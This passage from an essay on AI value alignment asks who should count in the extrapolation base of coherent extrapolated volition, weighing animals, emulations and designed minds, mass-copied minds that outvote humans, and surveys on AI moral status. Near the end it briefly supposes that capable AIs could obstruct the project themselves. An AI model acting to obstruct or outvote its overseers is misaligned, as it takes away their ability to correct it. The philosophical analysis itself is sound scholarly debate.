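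The small fall among students who didn't see the film could easily be due to chance. But when the researchers counted purchases of every size, meat fell from 30 to 25 percent in that group, which is only just statistically significant. So an argument and a discussion may be enough to change what people buy, but seeing the animals as well seems to help.

Opinions moved far in little time, which is encouraging for Yudkowsky. However, the first study's students read an article against eating meat and none defending it, though their teachers raised points on both sides. A good article on the other side might have moved some of them back. The effect may also fade. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment at another college in which students who learned about meat's effects on health and the climate bought less meat at first, but had almost returned to their old habits by the end of the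 year.

The students' opinions and their lunch purchases also suggested different preferences. In the second study, 20 percent of purchases by students who thought eating meat was unethical contained meat, compared with 26 percent of purchases by those who didn't. An AI would have to decide whether a student who condemns meat but buys a chicken sandwich really wants to protect chickens, as it would with Baum's environmentalist who drives too fast. CEV would probably favour the considered opinion, which would be better for chickens.

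Other students seem to have had an influence too. At the end of each discussion, Schwitzgebel and colleagues let students pledge anonymously to avoid meat for a day. In one group 5 percent pledged, and in another 79 percent did. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. If an hour with a different group can make this much difference, it may matter a good deal whom people mature with in CEV.

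Professional philosophers have had much longer to think about whether it is permissible to eat animals, and they still disagree. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 48 percent of the 1,764 philosophers who answered a question about food in 2020 accepted or leaned towards the view that it is ordinarily permissible to eat both animals and animal products. Twenty-six percent thought it permissible to eat animal products but not animals, and 18 percent thought it wrong to eat either. A few chose more than one answer. Not all of them specialize in ethics, but they are probably more used to weighing moral arguments than most people.

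Some of this disagreement might disappear if the philosophers knew more. In the same survey, 65 percent of those who answered a question about other minds thought that some fish are conscious, and 35 percent thought that some flies are. Idealized philosophers would know whether these animals are conscious, if anyone can. But 89 percent of the respondents already thought that some cats are conscious, and most of them would presumably say the same about pigs. A philosopher who knows that a pig can suffer and still thinks eating one is permissible may not be missing any fact about pigs.

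The students moved in the direction Yudkowsky would hope for, and the philosophers didn't all reach the same view, but neither result is much evidence of where idealized people would end up. A student after 50 minutes and a professor after 40 years are both far from the people in his model, who would know everything the AI knew and have considered all the arguments. The researchers also asked only about eating animals, and someone could give up meat for life and still think it absurd for a cow to have a say in the future of the Earth.

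## Digital minds

Engineers can choose what a digital mind wants, unlike an ox's mind, which evolved, and can make as many copies as their hardware will run. Someone who disliked what humans agreed on could build a few billion digital voters who disagreed. Agreement among humans therefore settles less here than in any other dispute about the base.

### Emulations and designed minds

An *emulation* is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think and act as that person would. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think an accurate enough emulation would be conscious, and that Anna could survive as one much as she might survive a coma. They also propose that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Designers who accept this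 principle can't leave emulated Anna out of the base just because she runs on silicon.

On the day of the scan, Anna's emulation has all her memories and opinions, so its idealized ranking should match hers except where her wishes are about herself. For example, each wants to be the one who lives with Anna's daughter, so their wishes conflict. But if idealized humans would agree despite having wishes like these, a new emulation should agree with them too.

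It might not cover the same emulation a year later. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect digital minds with humanlike abilities to think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, emulated Anna would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, and she might edit her own character during that time. Designers who wanted to include only humans would have to decide when she had stopped being human.

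A *designed mind* is one whose makers choose what it wants, rather than copying a person. AI systems that learn from human writing fall between copies and designed minds, because they pick up human norms but their developers then train them towards particular aims. Shulman and Bostrom note that some digital minds could differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Engineers could build a mind whose only desire was for there to be at least fourteen stars, or for somebody to press a certain red button.

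### Building a mind that disagrees

Suppose all idealized humans would rather leave the Moon as it is, and a company builds a mind called Dex that wants to cover the Moon with computers. Universal convergence is then false, unless idealization would change what Dex wants.

Yudkowsky's formula would change little about Dex's wishes. Dex already knows what the Moon is like and how sorry people would be to lose it. The formula removed Fred's hatred because Fred disapproved of it, but the company has made sure that Dex approves of all its own wishes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could make digital minds more unified than human ones. A woman whose parents raised her to be obedient may find on reflection that part of her resents it, but Dex would find no such part in itself.

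A moral realist such as Michael Smith would deny that this mind is possible. If all fully rational creatures come to want the same things, either Dex would come to agree with the humans or its reasoning is still flawed. Baum mentions a suggestion that sufficiently advanced AIs might equal or surpass humans in ethical reasoning. In that case, Dex might be right about the Moon and the humans mistaken.

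Engineers could partly test Smith's view by building such minds and arguing with them. If one after another gave up its strange aim without having been trained to, that would be striking evidence for his view. But if Dex heard every known argument and still wanted the computers, Smith could say it needed to think longer. Designers can't wait for this dispute to end, because their AI has to run some definite procedure. If the procedure leaves Dex's wish alone, including Dex in the base can change the result, whatever a perfectly rational Dex would have wanted. If the designers keep adjusting the procedure until Dex agrees with the humans, they have chosen the conclusion themselves.

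Whether universal convergence is true therefore depends partly on which digital minds people build. Bostrom and Shulman recommend creating minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population, so that an arrangement that suits nearly everyone remains possible. This is sensible advice, but a single company could make universal convergence false by ignoring it.

### A month of copying

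Software is quick and easy to copy, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that people can keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn enough to pay for it. Population growth that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of a lifetime. They say that if digital minds became an enormous majority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle those minds to political control, including over welfare payments and property law.

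Baum has the same worry about AIs with standing, which "could easily drown out the human population". Bacteria also outnumber us, but he notes that only AI could combine such numbers with minds at least as sophisticated as ours. The reasons for giving an ant very little weight would hardly apply to an emulation of Anna.

Suppose the AI adds up the strength of everyone's wishes. Each of the 8 billion humans prefers to leave the Moon alone by 0.4, for a total of 3.2 billion. A million emulations of Anna, who agrees, would raise this to 3.2004 billion, but neither they nor a trillion emulations would change the outcome. Each copy of Dex prefers the computers by 1. The company starts with one copy and doubles the number every day (an invented rate). The last column of the table uses the cautious rule from the wild land example, which requires one side's total to be at least twice the other's.

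| Day | Copies of Dex (billions) | Choice if the AI adds up wishes | Choice under the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.07 | Leave the Moon alone | Leave the Moon alone |
| 31 | 2.15 | Leave the Moon alone | No action |
| 32 | 4.29 | Computers | No action |
| 33 | 8.59 | Computers | Computers |

The humans agree completely throughout. The cautious rule delays the computers by one day. Counting each copy as a thousandth of a person would delay them by ten days, because ten daily doublings multiply a population by about a thousand.

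The company might not need more copies. Bostrom and Shulman think running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once, and that speeding it up fits the same experience into less time. If designers weighted each mind by how much it experienced in a year, the company could gain influence by buying faster computers. If every mind got one vote however fast it ran, the company would gain more influence by running a huge number of slow ones. Some methods of giving every agent an equal say are based only on the structure of its preferences. Shulman and Bostrom object that such a method could give a digital thermostat the same weight as a much more complex mind.

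They also ask what rules people would accept for themselves. If humans could make exact duplicates of themselves, countries would probably change their constitutions so that nobody could win an election by paying for the most "voting-clones". For example, anyone who made duplicates might have to share a single vote with them. Under that rule, four billion copies of Dex would share one vote. Applying the rule to machines would be hard to call prejudice if people would accept it for their own duplicates.

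But the company could make each copy slightly different, so that one wanted to start on the near side of the Moon and another on the far side. Shulman and Bostrom think it may be unclear whether even an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. Identical twins get a vote each, but nobody can create four billion twins before an election. Two emulations of Anna who had lived apart for fifty years might fairly resent having half a vote each. Designers would need to decide how different two minds must be to get separate votes. Even if idealized humans all agreed on an answer, they would be deciding how much power to give to minds that might outvote them.

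Humans and digital minds might still reach a deal. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99 percent of all resources to digital minds that can get far more well-being out of them, and 0.01 percent to humans. Digital minds could make the world so rich that ordinary people might find this split at least 90 percent as good as having everything. It would be difficult to stop the stronger side from breaking the deal later. One suggestion is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep it. Most voters would then support the deal, but only because somebody had built them to, so their support would be poor evidence that the deal was fair.

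### Manipulating the base

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) counts any action as manipulation if it changes a society's combined values so that the person responsible gets a result they prefer. In one example, one country spends its money on AI and another on weapons. The first builds an AI that will follow the values of everyone alive. The second then kills everybody in the first, and the AI follows the values of the people who are left.

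Past killings may already have biased the extrapolation base. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other populations do, and that many more Indigenous people would be alive today without genocide. An AI that counts only living people therefore gives more influence to the side that did the killing.

Human convergence would make such killing pointless, since the survivors' idealized wishes would match the victims'. But it would deter only attackers who believed in it. It offers no protection against the mass production of digital minds, which Baum says could be as simple as copying software onto new hardware. A rival might then hack the copies, and because they would all have the same weaknesses, one attack could change billions of votes. He thinks this might be a reason to deny such minds standing.

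Designers can manipulate the base too. They could list every base that has a respectable argument behind it, work out which one would lead to the future they want, and publish only the argument for that one. In Baum's words, they would be choosing "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason". Other people would see only the published argument, so the choice would look neutral to them.

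Baum's definition also covers good actions, such as the campaign for women's suffrage, which changed results by changing who could vote. Adding voters can be just, or it can be a way to rig an election. As with the owners and tenants, a vote can't settle which it is.

In his earlier paper, Baum says it would arguably be unjust to exclude AIs merely because they would outvote us. He compares this to apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority denied the vote to the black majority. An important difference is that nobody had manufactured black South Africans to win an election. Still, the copies of Dex are not to blame for their maker's plan, and they may have as much moral status as anyone. Bostrom and Shulman would nonetheless allow limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced minds, to remove a reason for producing them. With less political power, such minds would depend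 more on other people's concern for them.

### When 90 percent would accept slavery

Yudkowsky's "selfish bastards" case shows how that concern could fail. On Arbital, he supposes that 90 percent of extrapolated humanity would happily own artificial people as slaves, and would enjoy the power so much that even strong objections from the other 10 percent could not stop them. A minority might protect animals if the majority were nearly indifferent to them, but it could not protect the slaves in this case.

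His remedy is the contributors' veto, with a fallback that leaves out people's selfish side. He adds rules to keep either side from bargaining. If the extrapolated people worry about a veto, the AI deletes the worry so that it doesn't change what they choose. The contributors may not reject a tolerable result in the hope of a better one from the fallback. If someone complains that fairness requires running the fallback anyway, the contributors can answer, "Our own power may not be used against us."

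Yudkowsky could deny that these checks imply that human agreement can be wrong about outsiders. On his theory of what "right" means, the majority is wrong by the standard of Fred and Grace's own extrapolated volitions, which is still a human standard.

Suppose the other 10 percent come to agree with the majority. Human convergence is then true, but the check is useless, because the contributors are human and will approve too. The slaves suffer as much as before. Yudkowsky says that deferring to the 90 percent would be unfair to the artificial people, and it is hard to see why it would become fair once every human agreed. His example makes it easier to believe that all idealized humans could be wrong, though his procedure doesn't require him to admit this.

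He might reply that if everyone stopped objecting after learning all the facts, our present horror would turn out to be a mistake, like the abolitionists' horror at interracial marriage. This would be a good reply if people had discovered that artificial people felt nothing, but in his example the owners really do hurt them.

The check also depends on the contributors being kinder than most people. If Fred, Grace and Evelyn were a random sample of humanity, the chance that all three belonged to the kindest 10 percent would be one in a thousand. Yudkowsky assumes they aren't, but the people who invest in creating digital minds may also have the most to gain from owning them.

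The fallback requires another decision about who counts. Suppose Ben respects every human being but regards all digital minds as tools. The AI will discard this part of Ben as selfish only if digital minds are among the others he ought to care about, so the designers have to decide whether they are before running the fallback. If the designers include digital minds, they will also need a reason not to discard the part of Ben that doesn't care about cows.

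Including the artificial people in the base might not help them either. If their makers had designed them to love serving, everyone in the base, including the slaves, might agree on slavery. Bostrom and Shulman warn that engineered consent is not a reliable safeguard. They would avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

Shulman and Bostrom don't think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motives. They point out that a programmer has to choose some motives, whereas parents can leave their child's genes alone. Their advice about miserable minds makes sense because they care about how a mind's life goes as well as what it endorses. Under CEV, the slaves' welfare counts only if somebody in the base wants it to, and in this example nobody does.

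### What people think about AI now

People disagree a good deal about whether AI systems have moral status or ever could. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers. The median estimates were a 90 percent chance that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle and a 65 percent chance that they will exist by 2100. Some of these experts study digital minds for a living, so they may take the idea more seriously than most people do.

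In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues put similar questions to 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The table shows each group's median probability. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so people might answer differently now.

| An AI system with subjective experience... | AI researchers | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| exists now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
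| will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| will never exist | 10% | 25% |

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a paper on how well countries have prepared for artificial sentience, cites a survey in which one in five American adults already believed that some AI systems were sentient and 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked people to suppose they were confident that an AI system had experiences. Large majorities thought it should be accountable for its actions. More people agreed than disagreed that it deserved some protection, such as legal protection or the kind of care people give pets. Autonomy and political rights such as voting were among the least popular ideas. Respondents were therefore more willing to protect such a system than to give it a say in decisions. But they supported protecting AI systems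 much less than protecting animals, and about as much as protecting businesses.

Many people would rather avoid the problem. Forty-one percent of the American adults surveyed, but only 17 percent of the AI researchers, thought developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience. Baum quotes Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks machines should be "inferior by design" and have no rights. Baum replies that this could mean giving up some of the most capable AIs.

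Developers disagree too. Dreksler and colleagues report that Anthropic has begun to assess whether the welfare of its AI systems might be a concern, while Microsoft's head of AI has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous".

In a speech to AI scientists at the Vatican (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*), Pope Leo XIV said that machines are tools and not persons. He quoted his own encyclical, in which he denies that AI systems have experiences or feel joy or pain. He also warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed to confront "a faceless entity" (in the English translation). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who heard the speech, endorses this and the Pope's other main points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

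The warning about responsibility could be right even if the Pope is wrong about experience. If Dex's copies voted to cover the Moon with computers, the company could say the voters had decided, even though it had built them to decide that way. However, a law holding makers responsible for the minds they create might deal with this without denying those minds all rights.

The coalition defence of a humans-only base depends on what powerful people find outrageous, so current opinion matters to it. Perhaps few people today would be outraged on behalf of AI systems, but capable AIs could obstruct the project themselves. Bostrom and Shulman note that on contractarian views, AIs that could greatly help or harm us may have a stronger claim to consideration. If the base included whoever could obstruct the project, it would admit a dangerous AI before a harmless one.

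These surveys show where people would begin their reflection, but they might end up somewhere else. Idealized people would know whether a given AI system felt anything, if anyone can know that, so disagreements that depend on this fact might disappear. But Dreksler's respondents were reluctant to give AI systems a vote even when supposing that the systems had experiences. Learning that an AI can suffer might therefore persuade people to protect it but not to give it a say.
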